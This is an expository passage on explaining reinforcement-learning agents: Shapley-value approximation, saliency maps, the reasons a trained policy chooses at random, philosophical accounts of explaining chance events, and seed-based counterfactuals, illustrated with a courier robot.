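Exact Shapley values require $w(C)$ for every combination of features. With 36 features there are about 69 billion combinations, and each requires an average over many states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which replaces the exact calculation with trained networks.

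To explain behaviour, one network receives states with random features masked and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. It can't tell apart states that look the same after masking, so the squared error is lowest when it outputs their average, which is the $w(C)$ the framework needs. Another network then learns the shares $\hat\phi_i$ by minimising

$$\Big(\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) - \tilde{\pi}_s^a(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C} \hat{\phi}_i(s,a)\Big)^2$$

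over many random combinations $C$, drawn in proportion to Shapley's weights. A final correction, equal for every feature, makes the shares add up to the right total. Outcomes are harder, because each combination of a state and a set of hidden features defines a slightly different policy with its own returns. FastSVERL trains a single value network for all of them, with the state being explained and the hidden features as extra inputs.

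The main test used a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough for exact calculation. The mean squared errors for behaviour averages, outcome averages and outcome shares were all below 0.01. That bound allows a typical error of up to 0.1, which would matter for a share of 0.25. Networks that learned from another network's approximations were also less accurate than those given exact values, because errors accumulate.

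In the largest version, with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, the two networks for behaviour converged after about 1.2 million and 0.7 million training updates, roughly as many as in versions with far fewer states. Nobody can calculate the exact shares for a version this large, and the final training loss doesn't show whether the estimates are accurate, because it only measures how well the second network fits the first one's output, which may itself be wrong. In one position, the shares went mainly to the three most recent guesses, which were enough to narrow down the code, and almost none went to an earlier guess that had become redundant. This pattern is plausible, but it doesn't show that the individual shares are correct.

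Beechey and Şimşek also tried replacing the first network with a single randomly chosen state that matches the known features. In the small game, this halved total training time and was as accurate as using exact averages. With many features, matching states may be hard to find in the agent's recorded experience.

Explanations can also go out of date while an agent is still learning. When the explaining networks received only one or two updates per policy update, their errors rose sharply whenever the policy changed quickly. With ten or more, the errors stayed fairly low.

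### Saliency maps, the earlier approach

Before this work, researchers who studied agents that play video games from screen images mostly used saliency maps, which colour the parts of the image that affect the network's output most. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the screen, run the network again and record how much its output changes, then repeat this across the image. They make separate maps for an agent's actor and critic:

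$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z(I) - z(I') \rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2$$

Here $I$ is the original image, $I'$ is the blurred one, $V$ is the critic's estimate, and $z$ is the list of scores that the actor turns into probabilities.

The two maps generally highlighted very different regions. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break a wall of bricks, the actor's map came to centre on the ball and paddle. The critic's map highlighted the corner where the agent was digging a tunnel through the wall. This is further evidence that the value and the choice need separate explanations.

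Greydanus and colleagues also tested the maps on agents whose reliance on a particular input was known. They trained agents to imitate an expert, with the expert's preferred move encoded in pixels added to the screen. Control agents saw random pixels in the same place. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps showed clearly which ones relied on the added pixels.

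A saliency map can show that an input matters but not how, partly because the formula squares the changes and adds them up over all actions. A bright patch could have raised the probability of the chosen action, lowered it, or had no effect on the probabilities. For example, if blurring a patch lowers the scores of both of the courier's routes by 1, $S_\pi$ is 1, but the robot still takes the short route 73% of the time. SARFA, which Puri and colleagues proposed in 2020, is designed to pick out features that are specific and relevant to the action being explained.

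People usually want to know about objects and intentions, and the evidence for saliency maps is less favourable there. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain agents' behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experiments. They then tested three claims of this kind by changing the game itself rather than blurring the image.

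The best-known claim was that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels, which often appear bright on saliency maps. If agents do this, a tunnel should stay bright when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel became less salient when shifted one way and more salient when shifted the other. The tunnel's brightness was therefore weak evidence of aiming, because it depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

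In saliency maps for Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. All four changes affected the agent's reward, by different amounts, but the brightness of the score stayed much the same, and changes in brightness correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The map correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, but not which changes would reduce its reward the most. The remaining claim, that enemies become more salient as they get closer, also failed, because moving them nearer or further away had almost no effect on their salience.

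These experiments show that a plausible interpretation of a saliency map can fail a direct test, but they used one type of agent and two games, so they don't show that every interpretation is wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses rather than as explanations. They also note that the game could not produce a blurred patch, so the network's response to one may be meaningless. Marginal hiding has the same weakness.

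In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five saliency-map methods, including blurring and SARFA, on agents trained with DQN. In one test they replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. If a map is faithful, this should change it considerably. The blurring method's maps depended less on the output layer than those of a simpler method that covers patches of the image. This is a concern for explaining choices, because the output layer produces a separate value for each action.

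Their other test started from a fully obscured screen and uncovered the pixels that each map ranked highest, to see how quickly the agent's output recovered. A Q-value combines how good the state is with how good the action is, so they measured recovery both in the Q-value itself and in the action's advantage over the average. The methods' performance differed considerably between the two measures. A map that accurately shows why an agent expects a high score may therefore be a poor guide to why it chose a particular action.

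## Why would a trained policy choose at random?

A dry floor raises the Boltzmann courier's probability of taking the short route from 39% to 73%, but that doesn't explain why the courier chooses at random at all. It does worse by doing so, averaging 5.73 per trip at temperature 1, compared with 6 for the greedy courier.

This holds generally. If an agent sees the full state, has no opponent and wants only the highest expected return, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every random one. (The standard theorem covers finitely many states and actions, with discounting.) The value of a state under a random policy is a weighted average of its action values, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it:

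$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, q_\pi(s,a) \;\le\; \max_a q_\pi(s,a)$$

Moving all the probability to the best action therefore never makes the agent worse off, and doing this in every state produces a deterministic policy.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that, oddly, giving a softmax agent an extra option can lower its average return. Suppose a third route opens, worth only 3. The greedy courier ignores it, but the Boltzmann courier takes it on 3.5% of days, and its average return falls from 5.73 to 5.64. So a random policy needs a reason, and a good explanation of the 27% depends on which reason applies.

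### Exploration

An agent that is still learning doesn't know the action values, so it can't simply pick the best action. If the courier slipped several times on its first few trips by the short route, a greedy robot would switch to the long route and might never discover that the short one is better. Occasional random choices let it keep gathering evidence about both routes.

An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent with $k$ actions gives each non-greedy action a probability of $\varepsilon/k$, however bad that action is. For a courier with two routes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the values determine which route is the favourite, but the other route's 5% probability depends only on the designer's choice of $\varepsilon$ and the number of actions. Murphy also describes a variant that repeats a randomly chosen action for several steps, to stop the agent from constantly changing direction. If a user asks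 about the third of those steps, the explanation needs to mention the random choice made two steps earlier.

Other exploration rules make the probabilities depend on the agent's learning history. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes one that gives every state its own $\varepsilon$ and raises it where the value estimates are still changing a lot. Another, called pursuit, moves the greedy action's probability a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 at every update. If the courier's probability of taking the short route starts at 50% and the fraction is 0.1, it reaches 83% after ten updates with that route in the lead. The size of the lead makes no difference, so the 83% reflects how long the short route has been ahead.

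Thompson sampling, a form of probability matching, uses the agent's knowledge uncertainty. The agent draws one possible version of the environment from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that version, for example until the end of the episode. It therefore takes each action with the probability it assigns to that action being best. Suppose the courier began with every slip rate equally likely, and then slipped on 3 of 50 trips. It now believes there is about a 4% chance that the slip rate is above 15%, which would make the long route better, so it takes the long route on about 4% of days. After 5,000 trips with 500 slips, that probability would be practically zero. A Boltzmann courier at temperature 1 would still take the long route on 27% of days, because its probabilities depend on the estimated values and not on how much evidence supports them.

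"It is exploring" is a correct explanation only while the agent is learning. If a company sells the robot with a fixed network and $\varepsilon$ still at 0.1, the robot learns nothing from the long trips. It makes them because nobody switched off the exploration rule.

Even for a learning agent, randomness is a substitute for a calculation that is rarely feasible. In principle, the agent could include its own beliefs in the state, update them with Bayes' rule, and plan which experiments are worth doing. Murphy notes that solving this larger problem would give optimal exploration. If the earlier argument applies here, the agent wouldn't need to randomise, because it can observe its own beliefs.

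### A bonus for randomness

Soft actor-critic and similar methods change the objective itself. They pay the agent a bonus in proportion to its policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

With two actions, the entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same one and about 0.69 if it splits them evenly. An agent with one choice left to make maximises

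$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a) + \tau\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$$

where the probabilities have to add up to 1. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ takes care of that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives, for every action,

$$Q(s,a) - \tau \ln \pi(a \mid s) - \tau - \lambda = 0$$

Both $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are the same for all actions, so they cancel when we subtract one action's equation from another's:

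$$\ln \frac{\pi(a_1 \mid s)}{\pi(a_2 \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2)}{\tau}$$

This is the Boltzmann policy again, and the courier robot still takes the short route 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5, but the temperature is now the weight that the designer gives to randomness in the objective. At a temperature of 1, the robot averages 5.73 in reward and 0.58 in bonus for randomness. The total of 6.31 is more than the 6 it would get by always taking the short route, so the robot loses nothing under its own objective by choosing at random.

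When more choices follow, the agent will collect more bonuses later, so its values have to include them. These are called soft values:

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big(R + \gamma V_{\text{soft}}(S')\big), \qquad V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - \tau \ln \pi(a \mid s)\big)$$

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated updates with these equations converge to a single solution, as they do with the ordinary Bellman equation.

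Suppose the courier first decides whether to lift the parcel, without penalty, or pass it to a colleague, which is worth exactly 6 and leaves nothing more to decide. Lifting leads to an average reward of only 5.73, but its soft value is 6.31 because the later choice of route earns a bonus of 0.58. At temperature 1, the courier therefore lifts the parcel 58% of the time, although passing it on would earn more reward. An explanation that charted only expected rewards would make passing it on look like the preferred action. A faithful chart would show the bonus separately, as MacGlashan and colleagues do when they treat it as one more type of reward.

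Some entropy bonuses work differently. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the entropy term that designers can add to PPO to keep it exploring. In the usual version, this term rewards randomness in each choice but isn't counted in the values of earlier choices. With a weight of 1 and enough training, a courier trained this way would value lifting the parcel at 5.73 and the alternative at 6, so it would lift the parcel only 43% of the time. An explainer therefore has to know which kind of bonus the agent was trained with.

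Some methods also adjust the temperature during training until the policy reaches a target entropy. If the route were the courier's only decision and the target were 0.58, it would take the short route 73% of the time whether the gap between the routes' values was 1 or 10, because the temperature would rise with the gap. The target would therefore explain the 73%, and the values would explain only which route the courier prefers. With many states, the target normally applies to their average entropy, so the values still affect in which states the agent acts more randomly.

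Designers can also reward an agent for spreading its visits evenly over states rather than its probabilities over actions. *SEMDICE* (2025) gives an example in which one state leads to two others, and an agent that always takes the same action there never visits one of them. If the courier had to inspect both routes, its action probabilities would depend on how much of each route it still had to cover, and the reward from deliveries would not explain those probabilities.

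### What the bonus is good for

The derivation shows what an entropy bonus does to a policy, but not why anyone would want one. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, find the usual answer, exploration, unsatisfying because ordinary methods can also learn random policies, and many researchers train with the bonus but evaluate a deterministic version of the policy.

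Their own answer concerns goals that the agent can't see. Suppose a cookie is in one of two jars, and an agent keeps trying jars until it finds it. If the agent picks jar $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ on every try, and the cookie is there, it needs $1/\pi_i$ tries on average. With $p_i$ for the probability that the cookie is in jar $i$, the problem is to minimise

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{\pi_i}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \pi_i = \frac{\sqrt{p_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{p_j}}$$

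If the cookie is in the left jar with probability 80%, the best policy tries the left jar two thirds of the time and needs 1.8 tries on average. A policy that tries the left jar 80% of the time needs 2 tries on average, and one that always tries it never finds the cookie if it is in the right jar. The best policy tries each jar in proportion to the square root of $p_i$, the probability that the cookie is in jar $i$. Eysenbach and Levine show that an agent trained with an entropy bonus learns this policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of $p_i$.

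This result depends on the agent using the same policy on every try. An agent that remembered finding the left jar empty would look in the right one next, and would need only 1.2 tries on average. One of the paper's motivating examples is a doctor who prescribes another medicine when the last one fails, but a doctor would normally remember what the patient has already taken. The proof also shows that a suitable reward exists but not how to find it, as the paper acknowledges.

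The same researchers studied unexpected changes in the environment in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021). They trained two agents to push a puck to a goal and then put a barrier in the way. The deterministic policy from ordinary training almost always hit the barrier, while the policy trained with the bonus used many routes and often got round it. They also proved that the bonus protects an agent against a range of changes to the rewards or to the environment's behaviour, and that the guaranteed range is larger for more random policies. For changes in the environment's behaviour, the guarantee requires training the agent on a more pessimistic version of the reward, with a fairly large bonus.

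The bonus can also cause failure in tasks that need precise actions, as *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) found in experiments on several control problems. The courier that lifts a parcel it should have passed on is a small example of how this can happen.

If someone blocks the short route, the greedy courier fails every day, while the Boltzmann courier still delivers on 27% of days. That might be a good reason for a designer to add the bonus. But "the robot keeps the long route in reserve" would be an unfaithful explanation of the 27%, which came from the temperature and the gap in value between the routes. The robot would have learned the same probability even if nobody could ever block the short route.

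### States that look alike

A random policy can earn more reward than any fixed choice, even without a bonus for randomness, when the agent can't tell two situations apart. Murphy's example is an image of a door, which could match many places in a building, each requiring a different action.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) proves that an agent without memory can do better by choosing at random. Its example has two states that give the same observation. In each state, one action gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives $-R$ and leaves it where it is. The two actions swap roles between the states. An agent without memory that always takes the same action gets $R$ at most once and then $-R$ at every step. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is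 at best −8. Choosing each action half the time gives an expected return of 0, and an agent that could see the true state would get 10. The differences between these returns can be made arbitrarily large by increasing $R$.

A version for the courier has two identical rooms with the delivery point between them. The robot starts in either room with equal probability, each step costs 1, and delivery earns 10. If it always goes right, it delivers at once from the left-hand room but pushes against the far wall of the other room forever. If it goes left or right with equal probability, it needs two steps on average and earns 8. The two actions then have the same average value, since each is correct in one of the rooms:

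$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + 10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1 + 8) = 8$$

Comparing values therefore can't explain the 50%, which depends on both rooms together. Going right 60% of the time would save a third of a step from the left-hand room but add half a step from the other. Singh and colleagues show that such compromises may be unavoidable, because sometimes no single policy gives every observation its highest possible value. They also point out that the values Q-learning finds for look-alike states depend on how the agent behaved during training, since its behavior affects how often it visited each state.

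The robot could do better by remembering what it has tried. If it goes right first and then left, it needs 1.5 steps on average and earns 8.5. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, explain why an agent with complete memory never needs to choose at random. Choosing an action at random at every step is equivalent to choosing one complete deterministic plan at random at the start and following it. The random policy's value is therefore an average of the plans' values, and the best plan is at least as good as that average.

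Without such a memory, randomness can help. In one of their examples, an agent that observes nothing does best by taking one of its two actions about 39% of the time. But they prove that a deterministic policy can do as well as any random one if its rule can change from one time step to the next. So look-alike states justify randomness only for an agent that lacks this memory and follows an unchanging rule. Even then, the trained probabilities may not be the best ones. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996) notes that finding the best random policy of this kind is NP-hard. In practice, learning methods stop at a policy that small changes can't improve.

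### Opponents

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 if the sides are the same and loses 1 if they differ, and the opponent's payoffs are the reverse. If the opponent shows heads with probability $q$, heads is worth $2q - 1$ to the matcher and tails is worth $1 - 2q$. At $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$ both are worth 0, so the matcher has no reason to prefer either. The same holds for the opponent when the matcher shows heads half the time. Both players showing heads half the time is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own.

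Each player's probabilities are set by what makes the *other* player indifferent. Suppose a thief now waits on one of the courier's routes each day, and an ambush costs the robot 10. The thief gains 1 from an ambush on the short route and 2 on the long route, where it is easier to get away. If the robot takes the short route with probability $p$ and the thief waits there with probability $q$, each side is indifferent when

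$$p \times 1 = (1 - p) \times 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 6 - 10q = 5 - 10(1 - q)$$

The solution is $p = \tfrac{2}{3}$ and $q = 0.55$. Both routes are worth 0.5 to the robot, yet it takes the short route twice as often as the other. A Boltzmann policy with equal values would take each route half the time at any temperature, so the log-odds formula can't explain why the robot takes the short route two thirds of the time. If the short route were worth 8 instead of 6 before the risk of ambush, the thief would wait there 65% of the time, but the robot would still take it on two thirds of days.

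A faithful explanation has to include the fact that, at two thirds, neither route is a better place for the thief to wait. This reason for randomizing holds only if the thief responds to the robot's habits. If the thief waited on the short route 60% of the time whatever the robot did, the short route would be worth 0 and the long one 1, and the robot should always take the long one.

Game theorists disagree about what such probabilities mean. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, lecture notes by Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), gives two readings: players may really choose by probabilistic rules, or they may be uncertain about what their opponents will do. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* combines the second reading, which goes back to John Harsanyi, with the older idea that players randomise to hide their intentions. In its model, each player has a private estimate of how likely the opponent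 is to find out that player's strategy. Almost every player then has one strictly best choice, but the opponent can't predict it without knowing the estimate.

Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that the usual interpretation of "strategy" doesn't match how theorists use the word, and that this causes confusion. On the view Rubinstein endorses, an equilibrium strategy includes both a plan of action and the considerations that make the plan optimal. This view fits the courier well. Its policy does make random draws, so the first of the two readings is literally true of it, but a printout of its probabilities shows only the plan. The main consideration behind the two-thirds probability is that the thief gains twice as much on the long route, and the robot's network may contain no record of that.

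### Ties and unfinished training

Some probabilities have no such justification. At a slip rate of 15%, the courier's routes tie, so every split between them earns the same return. Without an entropy bonus, the objective rewards all splits equally, and the one the policy learns depends on its starting weights and chance events in training.

Unfinished training can leave a random policy even when one action is clearly better. Amin and colleagues note that methods which adjust a policy directly tend to shift probability towards the better actions slowly. To see how slowly, suppose the courier's actor has one adjustable number $\theta$, the log-odds of the short route. An average policy-gradient update with step size $\alpha$ is

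$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, p\,(1 - p)\,(6 - 5)$$

where $p$ is the probability of taking the short route. The factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks as $p$ nears 1, so progress slows down. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and an even split at the start, the robot reaches 73% after about 43 updates, 95% after about 250 and 99% after about 1,080. If training stopped at 43 updates, it would take the short route exactly as often as the Boltzmann courier at temperature 1, although it has no temperature. "The short route is better by 1" explains the direction of the preference, and the length of training explains why it is no stronger.

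The spread of a finished language model's probabilities may also partly reflect a sampling setting that its designers used only in training. Language models trained by reinforcement learning choose each word or part of a word at random, and designers can set the temperature for those draws. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) cites a result that one common training method makes the policy relatively more random if the training temperature is above 1, and less random if it is below 1.

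### Telling the reasons apart

The quickest check is to read the code, which shows whether the agent is still learning, which rule turns scores into probabilities, whether the objective includes an entropy bonus, and what the agent can observe and remember. This may be enough to explain why an $\varepsilon$-greedy agent chooses at random, but an actor trained with an entropy bonus could also do so because its training is unfinished or because it can't tell some states apart.

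Comparing several states can then help, because one probability fits many explanations. The courier's short route leads by 1 on dry days and trails by 3 on icy ones. The table shows how often three different robots would take it:

| Robot | Dry day | Icy day |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained with an entropy bonus, temperature 1 | 73% | 5% |
| $\varepsilon$-greedy, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 95% | 5% |
| No bonus, training stopped after 43 updates for each kind of day | 73% | 10% |

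For the robot with the bonus, the log-odds are 1 and −3, exactly proportional to the gaps. If an explainer plots log-odds against gaps in soft value for many states, the points for an agent with this bonus lie on a straight line through zero with a slope of $1/\tau$. The $\varepsilon$-greedy robot's points lie at only two heights, and the unfinished robot's log-odds of 1 and about −2.2 don't fit a line through zero. The critic's errors can also push points off the line, so a poor fit doesn't prove there is no bonus.

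When a policy gives clearly unequal probabilities to actions of equal value, that suggests a tie, look-alike states or an opponent. A developer can tell these causes apart by changing one condition and retraining the agent. If the courier in the identical rooms is given a memory, it should stop choosing at random. If the thief is made to use the short route at a fixed rate other than 55%, the robot facing the thief should settle on one route. If the routes are simply tied, retraining from different starting weights may produce a different split with the same average return.

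## Can anyone explain why this action was drawn and not another?

On Tuesday the courier robot took the long route. Its values and temperature explain why that route had a 27% chance. Suppose the robot had taken the short route on Monday. If its values and temperature were the same on both days, they can't explain why it took different routes.

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about whether anyone can explain an event that merely had some probability of happening, using examples such as radioactive atoms and rare illnesses. Their positions imply different answers about whether Tuesday's trip can be explained.

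### Must an explanation make the event likely?

Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, required any acceptable answer to "why did this happen?" to give grounds for expecting the event with certainty or at least reasonable probability. An explanation would therefore have worked as a prediction if someone had known it early enough. Anyone who knew the courier's policy on Tuesday morning would have predicted the short route, so on this view the policy doesn't explain what the robot did that day. Whether it explains Monday's trip depends on how much probability is enough. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, puts the threshold at 0.5. Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, describes it as fairly close to 1, so 73% would be too low.

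The best-known counterexample has almost the same odds as the courier's long route. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in about 25% of them. Michael Scriven argued that untreated syphilis explains a patient's paresis, even though a doctor who knew of the infection should have predicted that the patient would not develop it. Hempel objected that, by this reasoning, buying a ticket would explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes. The ticket does explain a little, namely why this man won and his neighbour without a ticket did not.

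Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, and Richard Jeffrey argued instead that improbable events can also have explanations. Sober gives an example from genetics. Two parents who each carry one copy of gene variant A and one of variant B have a child with two copies of A. This had only a 25% chance of happening, but the parents' genes and the way they combine explain it. For Jeffrey, explaining a chance outcome means describing the random process and its law, and "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". On this view, the policy explains Monday's trip and Tuesday's equally well.

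Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, supports this with a wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black one. If only probable outcomes have explanations, we can explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. Worse, we can't explain why it stopped at any particular red stop, although it had to stop at one of them to land on red. Jeffrey made an exception for outcomes so likely that we can treat them as certain. Railton rejects this too, because the same process produces both the near-certain outcome and, occasionally, the unlikely one, even though ignoring tiny chances is sensible when making a decision.

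Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, accepted most of these criticisms but still defended Hempel's requirement that an explanation make the event it explains probable. Mellor also required the probabilities to be objective, because people's expectations don't explain why coins land tails.

### State the chance, then add that it happened

Railton set out what an explanation of an improbable event should contain, using a uranium atom that decays within some very short interval. Uranium-238 atoms last 6.5 billion years on average, so the chance was minute. For the courier, the explanation would run as follows:

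1. An account of the mechanism, from which it follows that any robot with values of 6 and 5 and a Boltzmann policy at temperature 1 takes the long route with probability 0.27.
2. The fact that the courier was such a robot on Tuesday.
3. The conclusion that it had a 27% chance of taking the long route.
4. A note that it did.

The first three steps strictly deduce the probability that the robot would take the long route, but not that it took it. The last step adds that it did, which isn't part of the deduction. Without this step, we would have explained only a probability and not an event. We also need it to explain what happened next. The parcel arrived three steps later than it would have by the short route because the robot took the long one, not because it had a 27% chance of doing so.

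Whether an explanation of this kind is true doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Suppose half of all days are icy, and the robot has a 27% chance of taking the long route on a dry day and a 95% chance on an icy one. An operator who hasn't noticed that the robot responds to ice sees it take the long route on 61% of days, and tells a customer that the chance on Tuesday, a dry day, was 61%. Hempel's account made statistical explanations relative to current knowledge, so the 61% could be a good explanation until somebody discovered the effect of ice. On Railton's account it was false from the start, because Tuesday's chance was 27%.

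A customer may still feel that the question hasn't been answered. Railton thinks it is a mistake to demand more, because that amounts to asking for "chances without chance".

### Why this rather than that

Lewis's *Causal Explanation* argues that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Someone who asks a plain question, such as "why did the courier take the long route?", is asking for any such information. Even a chance event has a causal history to describe. The history of the courier's choice includes its training, its two values and its temperature.

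The answer to a contrastive question ("why the long route rather than the short one?") is something that would not have been in the history if the alternative had happened. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University had invited him. His liking for places with good philosophy and plenty of trains also helped cause the trip, but it would equally have helped cause a trip to one of the others. With a chance event, the same history could have led to either outcome, so nothing in it distinguishes the two.

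This holds whatever the probabilities are. If the courier's draw is pure chance, nobody can explain why it went long rather than short on Tuesday, or why it went short rather than long on Monday, even though short was much more likely. Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, argues that the plain question has this difficulty too, because even a chance event with a substantial explanation happens, in a sense, for no reason.

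Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls Lewis's kind of position an untenable compromise: if we can explain events that nothing determined, we can also explain why they happened rather than some alternative. As Sober reports the criterion, a fact $X$ is relevant to "why $E$ rather than $A$?" if it changes the probability of $E$, given that one of the two happened:

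$$P(E \mid X,\ E \text{ or } A) \neq P(E \mid E \text{ or } A)$$

This gives a sensible result on an icy day. Ice raises the probability of the long route from 61% to 95%, so "because the floor was icy" is relevant to why the robot took the long route rather than the short one. Lewis would object that the ice would have been there even if the robot had taken the short route that day, as it does on one icy day in twenty.

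On a dry Tuesday, the dry floor lowers the probability of the long route from 61% to 27%. It still counts as relevant to why the robot took that route, because the criterion requires only a change in probability. Sober objects that the criterion gives the same result if we swap $E$ and $A$, so it doesn't identify anything that favours the one that happened. A factor can therefore be relevant to the question without answering it. Sober's own condition adds that the causes must make $E$ more probable than $A$.

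Under that condition, the policy can't explain why the courier robot took the long route rather than the short one on Tuesday, since it had a 27% chance of taking the long route and a 73% chance of taking the short one. It can still explain other contrasts. If a third route worth 3 is open, the robot takes the long route on about 26% of days and the third on 3.5%. The long route's extra value of 2 then explains why the robot took it rather than the third. Designers of explanation screens could use this, because a user who asks "why the long route?" usually has an alternative in mind, and the values can explain the choice over some alternatives.

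### The logged seed

Most software takes its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. So the draw, which we have treated as pure chance until now, is usually determined by the formula and the seed. Suppose the courier's program takes the next number between 0 and 1 and chooses the short route if the number is below 0.73. On Tuesday the number was 0.9, so the program did not choose the short route.

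An engineer can reproduce the draw exactly from a log of the seed, the position in the random-number sequence, the action probabilities and the version of the sampling code. The seed alone may not be enough, because if a software update makes another part of the program take one number from the same sequence, every later draw changes. Small rounding differences in the network's output matter less, because they can change the action only when the random number falls very close to the boundary between two actions.

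The log changes the philosophical conclusions. Railton writes that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance", so strictly the four-step explanation doesn't apply to this robot. The 27% summarises how the program behaves over many seeds, but on Tuesday it mattered only as the cut-off that 0.9 exceeded. Lewis's contrastive question now has an answer, because the number 0.9 is in the history of the long trip and could not have been in the history of a short one.

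Sober's main thesis is that when a true deterministic theory and a true probabilistic theory both apply to the same outcomes, the deterministic one explains every true contrast among them, while the probabilistic one often can't. Here, the seed and the sampler make up the deterministic theory, and the policy is the probabilistic one.

Some devices take their random numbers from physical noise instead. With a log of the numbers, we can still replay the choice and say that the robot went long because the number was 0.9. But if the noise is truly random, nobody can say why the number was 0.9 rather than 0.5.

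Drawing the number 0.9 caused the robot to take the long route, since a number below 0.73 would have sent it the short way. But the number wasn't a reason to take the long route, because a reason would have to count in that route's favour. The number has no connection with the parcel, the floor or the thief, and if the sampler had listed the long route first, the same number would have sent the robot the short way. There may be a good reason to choose between the routes at random, but it wouldn't be a reason to take the route that was drawn.

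Even so, the log can be useful to someone who suspects a different cause. Lewis points out that "just coincidence" can be a real explanation, because it rules out a plot. A customer who asks why the parcel went the long way may suspect a blocked corridor, a faulty sensor, or priority for other customers. "The robot chooses at random, and nothing about your parcel affected the draw" is a good answer if the log supports it. An answer that cites the risk of slipping would be true of the robot's policy, but it would wrongly suggest that the risk was higher on Tuesday than on Monday.

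### Would it have gone long anyway?

Someone may still ask whether the robot would have taken the long route on Tuesday if the chance of a slip had been 5% instead of 10%. The short route would then have been worth 7, and the robot would have chosen it with probability 88%. But that probability applies to any day with a 5% risk. To answer the question about Tuesday, we have to keep the randomness in Tuesday's draw fixed and change only the risk.

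A structural causal model makes this precise by representing each event as a fixed function of its causes and some noise, so all the randomness is in the noise. Answering a counterfactual then takes three steps: work out what the noise must have been, change the cause, and run the function again with the same noise. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) proposed a particular function for choices among several options.

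It relies on an old sampling method, the Gumbel-max trick. The sampler divides each action's value by the temperature to get a score $\ell_a$, adds a separate noise term $g_a$, and takes the action with the highest total. Each noise term is $-\ln(-\ln u)$, where $u$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, which means that it falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. To find how often action $a$ wins, multiply the density of its total at $x$ by the probability that every other total is below $x$, and add up over all $x$:

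$$P(a \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{\ell_a - x} \exp\Big(-e^{-x} \sum_b e^{\ell_b}\Big)\, dx = \frac{e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_b e^{\ell_b}}$$

This is the Boltzmann policy. A robot that samples this way takes the short route 73% of the time, the same rate as a robot that compares a single random number with 0.73.

The two samplers can still give different results for Tuesday. Only the gap between the scores matters, so we can write them as 1 and 0 when the slip risk is 10%, and as 2 and 0 when it is 5%. Suppose the Gumbel-max sampler logged noise of 0.2 for the short route and 1.5 for the long one on Tuesday.

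| Sampler | Logged noise | At a 10% slip risk | At a 5% slip risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.2 and 1.5 | 1.2 against 1.5, so long | 2.2 against 1.5, so short |
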